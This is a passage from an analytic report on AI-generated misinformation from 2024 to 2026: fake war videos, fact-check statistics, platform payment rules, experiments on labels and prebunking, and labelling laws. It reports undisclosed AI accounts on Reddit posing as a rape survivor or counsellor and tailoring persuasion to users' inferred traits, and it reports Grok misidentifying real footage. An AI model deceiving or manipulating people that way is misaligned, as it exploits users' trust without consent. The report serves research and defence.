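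In the best-known attempt to test AI persuasion outside the laboratory, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers did not ask users for consent. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and some used guesses about a user's age, sex and politics that another model had made from the user's earlier posts.

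When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, they objected that the researchers had manipulated people who had not consented and had broken the forum's rule on disclosing AI. The researchers replied that disclosure would have spoiled the test, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. But checking the comments did not give users a choice about taking part, and some had talked to an invented person about painful experiences. The researchers eventually decided not to publish their results, though a draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human ones. Even if correct, that result applies to people who had publicly asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters do.

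## From mid-2025: realistic video, war footage and content made for profit

Nearly all the persuasion experiments used text. In 2024, a convincing video of an event that never happened was still hard to make. That changed in May 2025, when Google released Veo 3, which could turn a sentence into an eight-second clip with speech and background noise. In September, OpenAI released Sora 2 and an app for making such videos and watching other people's.

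### Veo 3 and Sora 2

Earlier video generators mostly produced silent clips. Someone who wanted a fake news report had to clone a voice and then match the speaker's lips to it with another program. Veo 3, a diffusion model, generates the picture and sound together, so speech matches the speaker's lips and explosions are heard as they appear on screen. By September 2025, Google charged software developers 40 cents a second for it, or $3.20 for a full eight-second clip.

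Eight seconds is long enough for a fake war video because genuine ones are often just as short. The shaking and blur that viewers expect in phone footage also hide a generator's mistakes. Fake news reports can also deceive people. In December 2025, an African leader believed an AI-generated news report about a military coup in France and sent it to President Emmanuel Macron, according to The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026).

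Google marked Veo's videos with its SynthID watermark, and OpenAI marked Sora's with signed metadata and a visible moving logo. Within days, other people offered programs that erased the logo. OpenAI's filters were also weak at first. In October 2025, NewsGuard asked Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims and got videos for 16.

OpenAI had promised that nobody could put a living person into a Sora video without permission, but its safeguards sometimes failed. *AI in the Age of Fake (Imagined) Content* (Shin, 2026) describes complaints from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, after which OpenAI apologised and tightened the safeguards. Stricter rules on likenesses protect actors and politicians but do little about a video of a burning city in which everyone on screen is invented.

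In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, about six months after launching it. By then Google had released an improved Veo, other companies sold similar generators, and people had copied Sora's clips to every large platform.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Five days into the war, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, thought the conflict might already have produced more viral AI fakes than any earlier one, according to the EBU's *AI on the frontlines*.

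Many of the fakes showed Iranian successes. Examples listed by ABC 17 News include a barrage of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, crowds fleeing an attack on an airport there, and captured American special forces held at gunpoint. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) mentions another video, said to show a CIA headquarters in Dubai in flames. Supporters of the other side had fakes too, including images of Iranian officials hiding in women's clothes.

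Estimates of the audience vary because they cover different material. The fakes that Sardarizadeh and other experts had identified drew tens of millions of views in nearly two weeks, according to ABC 17 News. BBC Verify estimated that AI videos and manipulated satellite images together drew hundreds of millions of views, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) describes a single pro-Iranian campaign that used tens of thousands of fake accounts and drew more than 145 million views in the first week, about 72% of them on TikTok.

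Cyabra sells software for detecting such campaigns, so it has a reason to find large ones. Its figures are also less dramatic than they look, because the views were spread over more than 37,000 items, an average of roughly 3,900 each. Probably a few items reached millions of people and most reached hardly anyone. The totals also don't measure how many people watched for more than a second or believed what they saw.

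Analysts disagree about who was responsible for the videos. FDD's *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026) attributes most of them to networks linked to the Iranian government, with Russian and Chinese outlets spreading them further. *AI (and More) Shaping Gulf War Perceptions in Europe* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes a more mixed group of accounts. Some supported Iran and some supported Israel, but many posted for money and had no evident interest in who won. Experts who spoke to BBC Verify also stressed money as a motive.

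A pro-Iranian video is weak evidence that its maker supports Iran. If pictures of Tel Aviv in ruins attract more viewers than pictures of it intact, someone who only wants advertising income will make the same video a propagandist would. Cyabra's evidence of coordination points to an organised campaign, but it covers only the accounts in that campaign. Supporting FDD's claim of a "majority" would require a count of all the videos and their makers, and nobody has published one.

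Russian propagandists also exploited the war. New TikTok accounts posted AI videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers complaining that Kyiv had sent 300 troops to the Persian Gulf and calling for an end to mobilisation at home. EDMO's Belgian and Dutch researchers attributed the videos to Russian propaganda.

### How fact-checkers exposed the fakes

Some AI fakes still contained visible mistakes. In a video of an explosion at a Bahraini skyscraper, fact-checkers spotted distorted human limbs and vehicles merging into one another, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Duplicated details showed that a picture of wrapped bodies after a strike on an Iranian school was also fake. The strike was real, but anyone who wanted to deny it could point to the fake picture.

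Old footage is easier to expose conclusively than AI video, because a fact-checker who finds the same video online from 2024 has proved that it doesn't show a strike in 2026. An AI video has no original to find, so the checker has to look for errors, test for a watermark, or check whether anyone else filmed an event that many people would have seen, such as a tower exploding in the middle of a city. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, warns that more realistic AI content is making this work harder.

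Much of the false material was made without AI. AFP's *'Narrative war'* (2026) describes pro-Iranian accounts reposting old videos to exaggerate the damage in Israel. Other people passed off scenes from the military video game Arma 3 as real combat. One compilation of supposed security-camera footage from Iranian bases combined three apparently AI-generated clips with a real one from the previous year.

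Disputed claims also spread as plain text. Tasnim, an Iranian outlet close to the military, published a claim that 650 American troops had been killed or wounded in two days. The American military replied that six had died, Euronews reports. The figures are not directly comparable because the Iranian one included the wounded, and both came from parties to the war.

Nobody has published the exact proportions of AI content, old footage and text among fact-checks about the war, but the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) has published counts that put an upper limit on the AI share. According to its *Disinformation About the US–Israel War on Iran* (2026), fact-checkers in the European Union and Norway reported 1,690 fact-checks for March. Of these, 665 were about the war, and 338 were about AI-made or AI-altered content on any subject. Even if all 338 concerned the war, they would make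 up only 51% of the war fact-checks.

The true share was lower, because some of the AI items were about other subjects, such as Hungary's election. In February, AI content made up about 17% of all fact-checks. If it made up the same share of the 1,025 March items unrelated to the war, about 174 of those items were AI fakes. That leaves 164 AI fakes about the war, or a quarter of the war items. A reasonable estimate is therefore between a quarter and a half. The other war items include old footage, mislabelled pictures and false statements, in unknown proportions.

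The twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 had followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to EDMO's *The First AI War*, Iranians posted so many genuine pictures in the first hours that researchers found no AI fakes, and some people wrongly dismissed authentic photographs. AI videos appeared after Iran fired back. EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025) reports that they were the most widely spread false content of the month across the EDMO network. EDMO thought they probably spread because video generators were cheap and real footage was scarce, partly because Israel had asked people not to share pictures of the places Iran had hit. Military censorship caused a similar shortage in 2026.

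### AI's share of fact-checks, 2024 to 2026

EDMO has asked its fact-checkers about AI content every month since 2023, so its briefs provide the best available time series. The table shows selected months.

| Month | Fact-checks | About AI-made or AI-altered content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,781 | 66 | 4% |
| June 2025 | 1,502 | 147 | 10% |
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
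| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

AI-generated misinformation started at a low level, and its subjects were often trivial. EDMO's *Disinformation About the Floods in Spain Goes Viral in November* (2024) mentions fake pictures of the boxer Mike Tyson with a Palestinian flag and of perfectly preserved medieval houses. The biggest false stories that month were conspiracy theories that blamed the floods on dams and weather control.

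The increase began before the Iran war of 2026. EDMO's *AI-Generated Disinformation Hits a New Record in October as Information Integrity Crumbles* (2025) recorded 12% for that month, and EDMO (2026) found another record in December. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran Fuel Disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes how the figure rose to 20% in January, as the United States captured Venezuela's president, protests took place in Iran, and immigration agents killed two people in Minneapolis. People used AI to invent a face for one of the agents.

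After March the share fell to about 11% in May, then rose to 15% in June. The Iran war accounted for only 1% of fact-checks by then, so war footage cannot explain the rise. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) attributes it mainly to AI videos of football fans, many of which were sexualised. The share dropped again in August and was back at 15% in September, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). Even in the months when it dropped, the share was well above that of any month in late 2024.

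Like the 2024 counts, the series measures what fact-checkers worked on rather than what people saw. EDMO's coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the figures come from a questionnaire sent to 55 organisations. Between 31 and 35 answered in the months shown here, and not always the same ones. A viral video checked by ten of them apparently counts ten times, so the figures give more weight to spectacular videos that cross borders without translation.

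Fact-checkers may also have become better at recognising AI, or more interested in it. The total number of fact-checks hardly grew, while those about AI rose from 66 to 338. Greater interest alone cannot explain a fivefold increase, but these figures do not show that a fifth of all misinformation is now made with AI.

### Content made for profit

Platforms pay some creators based on how many views their posts get. At a hypothetical rate of 50 cents per thousand views, a clip that costs $3.20 to make breaks even at 6,400 views. Someone who makes 100 such clips for $320 recovers the whole cost if just one reaches 640,000 views, even if nobody watches the rest. These creators have little reason to care whether a clip is true, and good reason to make another as soon as something frightening is in the news.

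In January 2026 the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita uncovered a network of TikTok accounts that made money by posting AI videos of protests in Iran and Venezuela and of pro-Palestinian demonstrations. Other creators made videos about a train crash in Spain and heavy snow in Kamchatka, and in September some apparently turned to floods in Nepal and Tibet. Disasters have no obvious political side, so money is a more likely motive than propaganda.

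AI-generated war footage partly counters Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Demand for pictures of a war rises within hours of the first strike, when genuine footage is scarce, and people can generate fake footage immediately. In earlier wars, people met this demand with old footage, so AI videos may have replaced some recycled ones and added fewer views than the totals suggest.

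Fake doctor videos rely on a simpler technique. A seller takes real footage of a trusted doctor or newsreader, clones the voice and changes the lips to fit a new script. SEE Check's *Disinformation in Southeast Europe in 2024* reports that Croatian fact-checkers were already finding the faces and voices of doctors, actors and politicians in advertisements for dubious medical products and investments that year. In June 2025, videos that imitated Latvian public television showed well-known doctors apparently claiming that COVID-19 vaccines had killed people. At least one of the videos advertised a miracle remedy.

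Such an advertisement can make money without going viral or convincing most viewers. If one viewer in 10,000 buys a useless €50 cream, 200,000 views bring in €1,000. The harm is more concrete than that of a political fake, because a patient may stop taking a medicine that works. But it is harder to measure, since victims buy privately and may never learn that the doctor was fake.

AI-written news sites earn money from advertisements that automated auctions place on their pages, often without the advertiser's knowledge. NewsGuard counts sites that publish mainly AI text with little human oversight, do not disclose it, and look like ordinary news outlets. It had found 49 by May 2023, 1,271 by May 2025 and more than 2,000 by October 2025. The count misses sites that NewsGuard has not found and does not measure readership. Much of what these sites publish is dull but not false. Because people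 rarely check the text, however, the sites also publish errors such as invented deaths and garbled accounts of court cases.

Other estimates are far larger. The Soufan Center cites the marketing firm Graphite, which examined 65,000 English-language web pages published between 2020 and 2025 and classified more than half as AI-generated. Graphite relied on an AI detector and included every kind of article, even product guides. It also found that AI-written articles seldom appeared in Google's search results, so most readers may rarely see them.

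### Rules on payments and search results

X changed its payment rules on the fourth day of the Iran war. On 3 March Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced that anyone who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without saying so would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. A second offence would end the payments permanently. X would identify offenders through community notes and through metadata or other signals from AI generators.

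The rule addresses the profit motive directly, and it is easier to defend than deleting posts because nobody has a right to be paid for a fake. But notes often arrive late, and files easily lose their metadata. Creators can also label a fake and keep the money. The rule doesn't cover old footage with a false caption, and it doesn't affect propagandists who never wanted X's payments. It also doesn't apply to TikTok, where most of the views in the campaign reported by Cyabra occurred.

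Nearly two weeks later, AI videos of captured American soldiers and burning embassies were still circulating on X, according to Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). Experts cited by EDMO also doubted that the rule would solve the problem. The rule did not stop the fakes, but it may have reduced them. No one can tell unless X publishes the number of suspensions and how much undisclosed AI footage paid accounts posted before and after 3 March.

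YouTube has a broader rule. In July 2025 it clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos do not qualify for payments, whether or not they are false. This could stop payments to an account that posts 50 nearly identical disaster clips a day, but not to one that makes a single convincing fake.

Google's search rules are similar. In March 2024 it banned "scaled content abuse", the production of large numbers of pages mainly to rank well in search results rather than to help anyone. The ban covers both human and AI writing, so Google doesn't have to prove who wrote a page. It can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results. Google later said that this and other changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%, more than the 40% it had expected.

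Google produced that figure itself, and outsiders cannot check how it defined low quality. Graphite's finding that AI articles seldom rank well is consistent with the figure, though many of those articles might have attracted few readers anyway. NewsGuard's count of AI news sites kept rising after the ban. Sites can still get visitors from social media, and a new site costs so little that its owner can afford to lose it.

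### Real footage dismissed as fake

In March 2026 a false rumour spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. Israel published real videos of him, but people replied that the videos were AI-generated. Some pointed to a supposed sixth finger on his hand. Looking for extra fingers had been standard advice for spotting AI pictures, and in this case it helped people reject real footage. EDMO's fact-checkers ranked the story among the four most widely circulated false stories in the EU that month.

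Chatbots added to the confusion, since people who used them to verify a video could end up with a less accurate understanding of it. When users asked X's chatbot Grok about genuine footage of a devastated school in the Iranian city of Minab, it wrongly replied that the footage came from Pakistan or Afghanistan. In another case, it misidentified a missile strike in Lebanon as a traditional festival in Spain.

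Netanyahu gained nothing from the claim that his videos were fake, so the rumour was not quite a case of the liar's dividend. The main experimental evidence on the dividend comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation.

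The false denials raised support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, and they worked better than an apology or silence. Schiff and colleagues suggest this is because a denial can make people unsure what happened and can rally supporters against the media or the other party. But when participants had seen the scandal on video, the denials brought no clear benefit.

That was reassuring at the time, because the most damaging evidence against politicians is often a recording. But the data come from 2020 to 2022, when few people had seen a realistic AI video of an invented event. A denial that seemed absurd then may now sound plausible. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with people who have used Sora or seen fake footage of Tel Aviv being bombed before assuming that video still offers the same protection.

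Widespread suspicion could also help news organisations that people have reason to trust. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante and colleagues (2025) tested this with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The newspaper showed a randomly chosen group how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Those readers' concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations, and their trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1.

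Yet their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% in the days after the experiment. Five months later, they were 1.1% more likely to have kept their subscriptions, which amounted to about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues argue that if readers find it harder to judge pictures for themselves, a source that checks them becomes more valuable, even to someone who trusts it slightly less.

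The effect on subscriptions is more persuasive than a survey answer because it involved readers' own money. But these readers already read a respected newspaper and knew to turn to it when they became worried. Someone who gets war news from TikTok and subscribes to nothing might respond to the same lesson by believing no one, or only the accounts they already agree with.

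## 2025 and 2026: experiments on labels, corrections and media literacy

Some false items get past every safeguard and platform rule, so researchers have also tested, mostly in online surveys, whether labels, corrections, warnings and short lessons help the people who see them. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based consortium of more than 500 researchers, has pooled such experiments twice. Its *Strategies for Improving the Global Information Environment* (2023) drew on 43 experiments and reported growing agreement on two remedies, labels and corrective information. When the panel reviewed experiments on AI-made misinformation in 2026, it was much less confident about labels.

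### The 2026 meta-analysis

The new review combines 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), write in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that giving people corrective information before they saw the misleading content worked most consistently. This lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations.

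A standard deviation measures how spread out people's ratings are. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the reduction is between 0.2 and 0.5 points. A reduction of this size would make the average person who received the information more sceptical than 57% to 67% of those who did not.

These "corrective" measures are brief explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes mistakes, and prompts to think about accuracy. The label is slightly misleading because they do not usually rebut a particular claim. Valenzuela and Herasimenka argue that even a modest effect becomes substantial on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. That is true only if users read the message and remember it when they see a fake, and people scrolling through a feed may do neither.

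Labels also lowered credibility slightly on average, but their effects depended heavily on design, wording, timing and source. Some had no effect, and badly designed ones can backfire. The panel therefore advises against relying on labels alone.

The review also found that people rated AI-written falsehoods as more accurate and credible in recent studies than in earlier ones, sometimes more so than true information. But they had become more suspicious of AI-made pictures and deepfakes. Valenzuela and Herasimenka conclude that text is now the more immediate danger. They think the review may understate this danger because most of the experiments used fixed passages rather than conversations with a chatbot.

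The trend in text is plausible because language models improved, but it comes from comparing studies whose topics and participants also changed from year to year. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) compared formats directly. It showed 982 Americans false claims about the missing airliner MH370 or the Russian invasion of Ukraine, either as text, with AI-generated still images, or with real videos taken out of context (cheapfakes). The images and videos were not generally more persuasive than text, except for the cheapfake video about Ukraine.

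The trend in pictures may already be out of date. Many people learned to be suspicious from crude fakes, such as hands with seven fingers, and few of the experiments can have used video as good as Veo 3's, which appeared in May 2025. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. The panel's scientists acknowledge that research takes years while generators change within months. They add that most of the experiments were run in the United States and Western Europe, under controlled conditions unlike a real feed.

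### Why the effects of labels vary

Part of the variation comes from the wording. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared labels about how a picture was made with labels about whether it could mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated picture that fact-checkers or journalists had found misleading. Some participants saw the post without a label, and the others saw it with one of several labels. In the first experiment, these labels were modelled on ones that platforms already used.

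Every label lowered belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, a "false" label that mentioned independent fact-checkers by 0.23, and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that both disclosed that AI had made the picture and warned that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

The labels had less effect on people's intentions to share posts. On average, they reduced the stated likelihood of sharing by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI made little difference. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people also share things because they are entertaining or personally relevant. For example, someone who likes a picture of the Pope in an unlikely coat may share it despite knowing it is fake.

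Since all the pictures were misleading, any loss of belief counted as an improvement. Other experiments have labelled both true and false content, with worse results. Wittenberg and colleagues cite a study in which an AI label made people less likely to believe or share both true and false news headlines, because they assumed that AI had invented the whole story. The Debrief, a news site, describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which disclosing AI authorship made correct scientific information less credible and misinformation more credible. Some people apparently treat a machine as an authority. A label with that effect would be worse than no label, although the sample was small.

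Labelling political messages as AI-generated may not make them less persuasive. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports an experiment in which AI-written messages shifted people's views of various policies by almost ten percentage points, and labelling them as AI-made did not reduce the effect.

These results may differ because learning that AI made something is a better reason to doubt some kinds of content than others. A photograph of an explosion is evidence only if a camera took it, so learning that AI made it removes the reason to believe in the explosion. The reasons given for a policy, however, are equally good or bad whoever wrote them. A single standard label is therefore unlikely to work equally well for pictures, news reports and arguments.

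Platforms also have to apply the labels. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, found a visible label on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation it identified, and most of the labelled posts were on TikTok. If a label lowers belief by 0.2 standard deviations and one fake in six is labelled, the average reduction across all the fakes is only about 0.03 standard deviations. People who get used to labels might also start to trust unlabelled fakes. The experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues could not detect this effect because each participant saw only one post.

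### Warnings about AI and corrections of specific claims

A general warning about AI can lower people's trust in AI-generated information without protecting them from being misled by it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Participants read a misleading article written by AI, some of them after reading a warning designed to lower their trust in AI-generated information. The researchers then measured how far the article influenced their reasoning.

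The warning lowered that trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A short disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading, like those that chatbots often display, had no effect either. One likely reason is that readers were not relying much on the source, since the article was just as influential when the researchers attributed it to a human.

In the second experiment, debunking did reduce the article's influence. Only the warning and debunking together removed it entirely. Debunking gives people a reason to reject a particular claim, as did the chatbot conversations that lowered belief in conspiracy theories.

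These findings seem to contradict the meta-analysis, in which general information given in advance was the most reliable remedy. The difference may lie in the measurements. The meta-analysis used ratings of how accurate or credible an item seemed, whereas Spearing and colleagues measured whether people used what they had read. A person can rate an article as doubtful and still rely on it, just as people often keep relying on a claim after accepting that it was false.

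The meta-analysis also does not show that corrections work better before exposure than after it. "Most consistent" means that the effect varied little between studies, and a more variable remedy could still have a larger effect. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2018 review in which debunking did better than forewarning and more recent work in which it did worse. In practice, a correction given afterwards can address exactly what people saw, but it often arrives late, as community notes do.

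### Discernment and suspicion

Tulin and colleagues tested whether lessons about generative AI make people better judges of the news or only more suspicious of it. In November 2023 they assigned 897 Canadian adults to one of three groups. One group watched a two-minute video explaining how to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to fake a news report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a similar video about art, in which the same tools produced a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news items, four genuine and four AI-generated, and judged whether the event in each one had happened.

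Suppose a reader judges 100 false stories and 100 true ones, and rejects 70 of the false ones and 30 of the true ones. After a lesson, the reader rejects 80 of the false ones, which looks like progress. But if the reader now also rejects 42 of the true ones, the lesson has only made the reader quicker to call things false. Tulin and colleagues separated the two effects with a pair of standard measures:

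d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of false stories the reader rejects, and F is the share of true stories the reader rejects. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 80% becomes 0.84. The first measure, d′, shows how well the reader tells true from false, and it is zero for someone who guesses. The second, c, shows the reader's general leaning, and it is negative for someone inclined to call things false.

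| | False stories rejected | True stories rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 70 | 30 | 1.0 | 0 |
| After a lesson that adds suspicion | 80 | 42 | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| After a lesson that improves discernment | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 |

Suspicion does much more harm in an ordinary feed, where false stories are rare. With 297 true items and 3 false ones a day, the suspicious reader catches one extra false item about every three days but wrongly rejects about 36 more true items every day.

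The real lesson had a similar effect to the suspicious one in the table, but weaker. People who had watched the disinformation video had 1.16 times the control group's odds of calling an item fake, which is roughly the difference between rejecting 50% of items and rejecting 54%. The increase did not differ detectably between genuine and false items. Discernment was almost the same in the two groups, with a d′ of 0.14 after the video and 0.12 without it, and neither group was much better than chance. In their comments, most viewers said the video had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

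The evidence for added suspicion is not very strong, because the groups differed significantly only in the analysis of individual answers, not on c. The video contained no advice on how to recognise a fake. It resembled the alarming news reports about AI that many people see, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of those reports than about the effects of a school course with practice and feedback.

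Tulin and colleagues point out that some media literacy lessons have reduced belief in both false and true news, but more so in false news. Researchers who subtract one rating from the other will then report better discernment, even though people trust accurate reporting less than before. The 0.17–0.43 range in the meta-analysis covers only ratings of misinformation, so it doesn't show whether belief in true news also fell.

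### Prebunking written by AI

Prebunking can target manipulation techniques in general or one particular claim. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind on 19,735 people, using short videos about common manipulation tactics. The videos helped people recognise manipulation, but the effects were small. Prebunking a particular claim is more precise, but every rumour needs a new message, and there may not be time to write one during an election campaign.

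A team from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Washington University in St. Louis and Cambridge tried to automate the writing of prebunking articles. Mitchell Linegar explains in Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* that this is difficult because the article has to describe the rumour clearly enough for people to understand it without making it convincing. The researchers gave a language model an article that promoted a false claim and asked it for a prebunking article. They reviewed the result, revised their instructions and repeated this until the article needed no more editing. They then used the same instructions, along with CISA's official answers to common questions, for five rumours about American elections.

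Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested the articles on 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 election. Half read a prebunking article about one of the rumours, and the control group read an AI-written article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that the team adapted this article from the right-wing site Breitbart. On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the prebunked group. The difference between the groups was smaller a week later but still statistically significant.

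Participants also became more confident about true facts about elections, so the articles did more than spread suspicion. Articles reviewed by a human did not work detectably better than those straight from the model. The method may still need people, because experts had already refined the instructions and the five rumours were familiar ones with official answers. After the 2025 cuts at CISA, there may be no official answer ready for a new rumour.

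A second experiment, which the team reported in July 2026 in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a conversation works better than an article. The team recruited 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article. Within each format, some received prebunking about non-citizen voting or errors on the voter rolls, and others received material on a neutral topic, such as making a plan to vote. All participants then read two published articles that promoted rumours about their assigned subject.

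Prebunking lowered belief in those rumours by 0.32 points on the same 11-point scale. When the researchers questioned 4,385 of the participants again, about a week after the election, the difference was 0.20 points, nearly two-thirds of the original effect. Republicans had started at about 7.0 and Democrats at about 2.5, so the original effect was about 7% of the gap between the parties. The chatbot and the article lowered belief by similar amounts, although the article groups had only 624 people, too few to detect a small difference. On this evidence, an election office with little money could publish the article instead of offering a chatbot.

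Prebunking about one subject also lowered belief in rumours about the other, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 at the second survey. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance. Surprisingly, the effect was larger for rumours that the prebunking had not mentioned, possibly because participants had just read two persuasive articles in favour of the rumours it did mention.

The effect on trust in elections was smaller. Confidence that officials would count the national vote accurately rose by 0.16 points, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the election. By then, Trump's victory had raised Republicans' confidence in the count several times more than the prebunking had. The first experiment also found no significant effect on this confidence after a week, but Caltech said in its 2026 announcement that the effect was still measurable then, apparently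 confusing it with the more durable effect on the rumours.

In both experiments, participants read the rebuttal a few minutes before the rumour. In practice, election officials would have to guess which rumour was coming and reach the people likely to hear it, some of whom would already believe it. The team has put a public demonstration of its tool online and hopes officials will use it.

### What experts would try first

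The experiments do not establish a clear order of priorities, and experts do not agree on one. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, surveyed 54 specialists between July 2025 and March 2026 and asked them to rank five remedies: government regulation, media literacy, watermarking, enforcement by platforms and technical detection. Government regulation was ranked first by 30% and last by 15%. Opinion on media literacy was more evenly divided, with 26% ranking it first and 24% last. The average ranks of the five remedies lay between 2.98 and 3.28, whereas complete disagreement would put every remedy at 3.

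When the experts rated each remedy separately on a seven-point scale, most viewed it favorably, with between 63% and 74% giving it at least a 5. They disagreed about which remedy should come first, a question that matters when a government or platform has a limited budget.

The survey is weak evidence on this question. Only about 12% of the people whom the researchers directly contacted took part, none of the respondents was based in Africa or Latin America, and 39% were AI researchers or developers. The survey's list of remedies also left out prebunking and debunking, which have some of the best experimental support. Loth and colleagues think prebunking deserved more attention and note that no respondent mentioned it.

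The experts also ranked the threats differently from IPIE, rating video as the most threatening form of AI disinformation (6.19 out of 7) and text as the least (5.57). This may be partly because the experts rated threats in general, while the panel's experiments measured belief. On health, however, the experts' average rating was highest for text, though the differences were small enough to have arisen by chance.

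## 2025 and 2026: laws on labels and election deepfakes

While those experts were answering the survey, several governments combined two of the remedies it listed, regulation and watermarking, in laws that require AI companies to mark what their models produce. Other laws restrict or ban deepfakes of candidates before an election. The deepfake laws raise harder questions about free speech, and a US federal judge has struck down two such laws in California.

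### Four labelling laws

The main labelling laws differ in whom they bind and in whether they require a visible label, a hidden mark or both.

| | In force | Who must act | What needs marking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Text, images, audio and video | Set by other laws |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Platforms and services that let people make or share AI media | Realistic AI-made or AI-altered sound and pictures | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |
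| European Union | 2 August 2026, with a later date for older generators | Makers of generators, and people who use them professionally | Hidden marks on all kinds of output; visible labels on deepfakes and some text | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California | 2 August 2026, rewritten on 30 September | Makers of generators open to the public | Images, audio and video | $5,000 per violation per day |

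China's measures cover the most steps between the generator and the viewer. AI services must put a hidden mark in each file's metadata and add a visible label where the content could confuse people. Platforms must then check uploads. They label a video as AI-made if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-made if the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, and as suspected if only the platform's own software finds signs of AI. Users may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but they are then responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

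The "suspected" label is an honest way to present a detector's result, but it reintroduces false alarms. A witness whose real footage of an accident is marked "suspected" may struggle to get the label removed.

India relies more on removal. Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) reports that platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to take down unlawful material after receiving a notice. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), they must also look for such material themselves. Routine editing and good-faith educational work are exempt. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour, its usual protection from liability for what users post (Vision IAS, 2026).

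Three hours is less time than most community notes on X take to appear, but it leaves platforms little time to find out whether a clip is fake, or whether a fake is satire. The rules also give platforms a reason to delete any post they are unsure about, because they risk their safe harbour if they wrongly keep it and lose almost nothing if they wrongly remove it.

### Which European duties apply now

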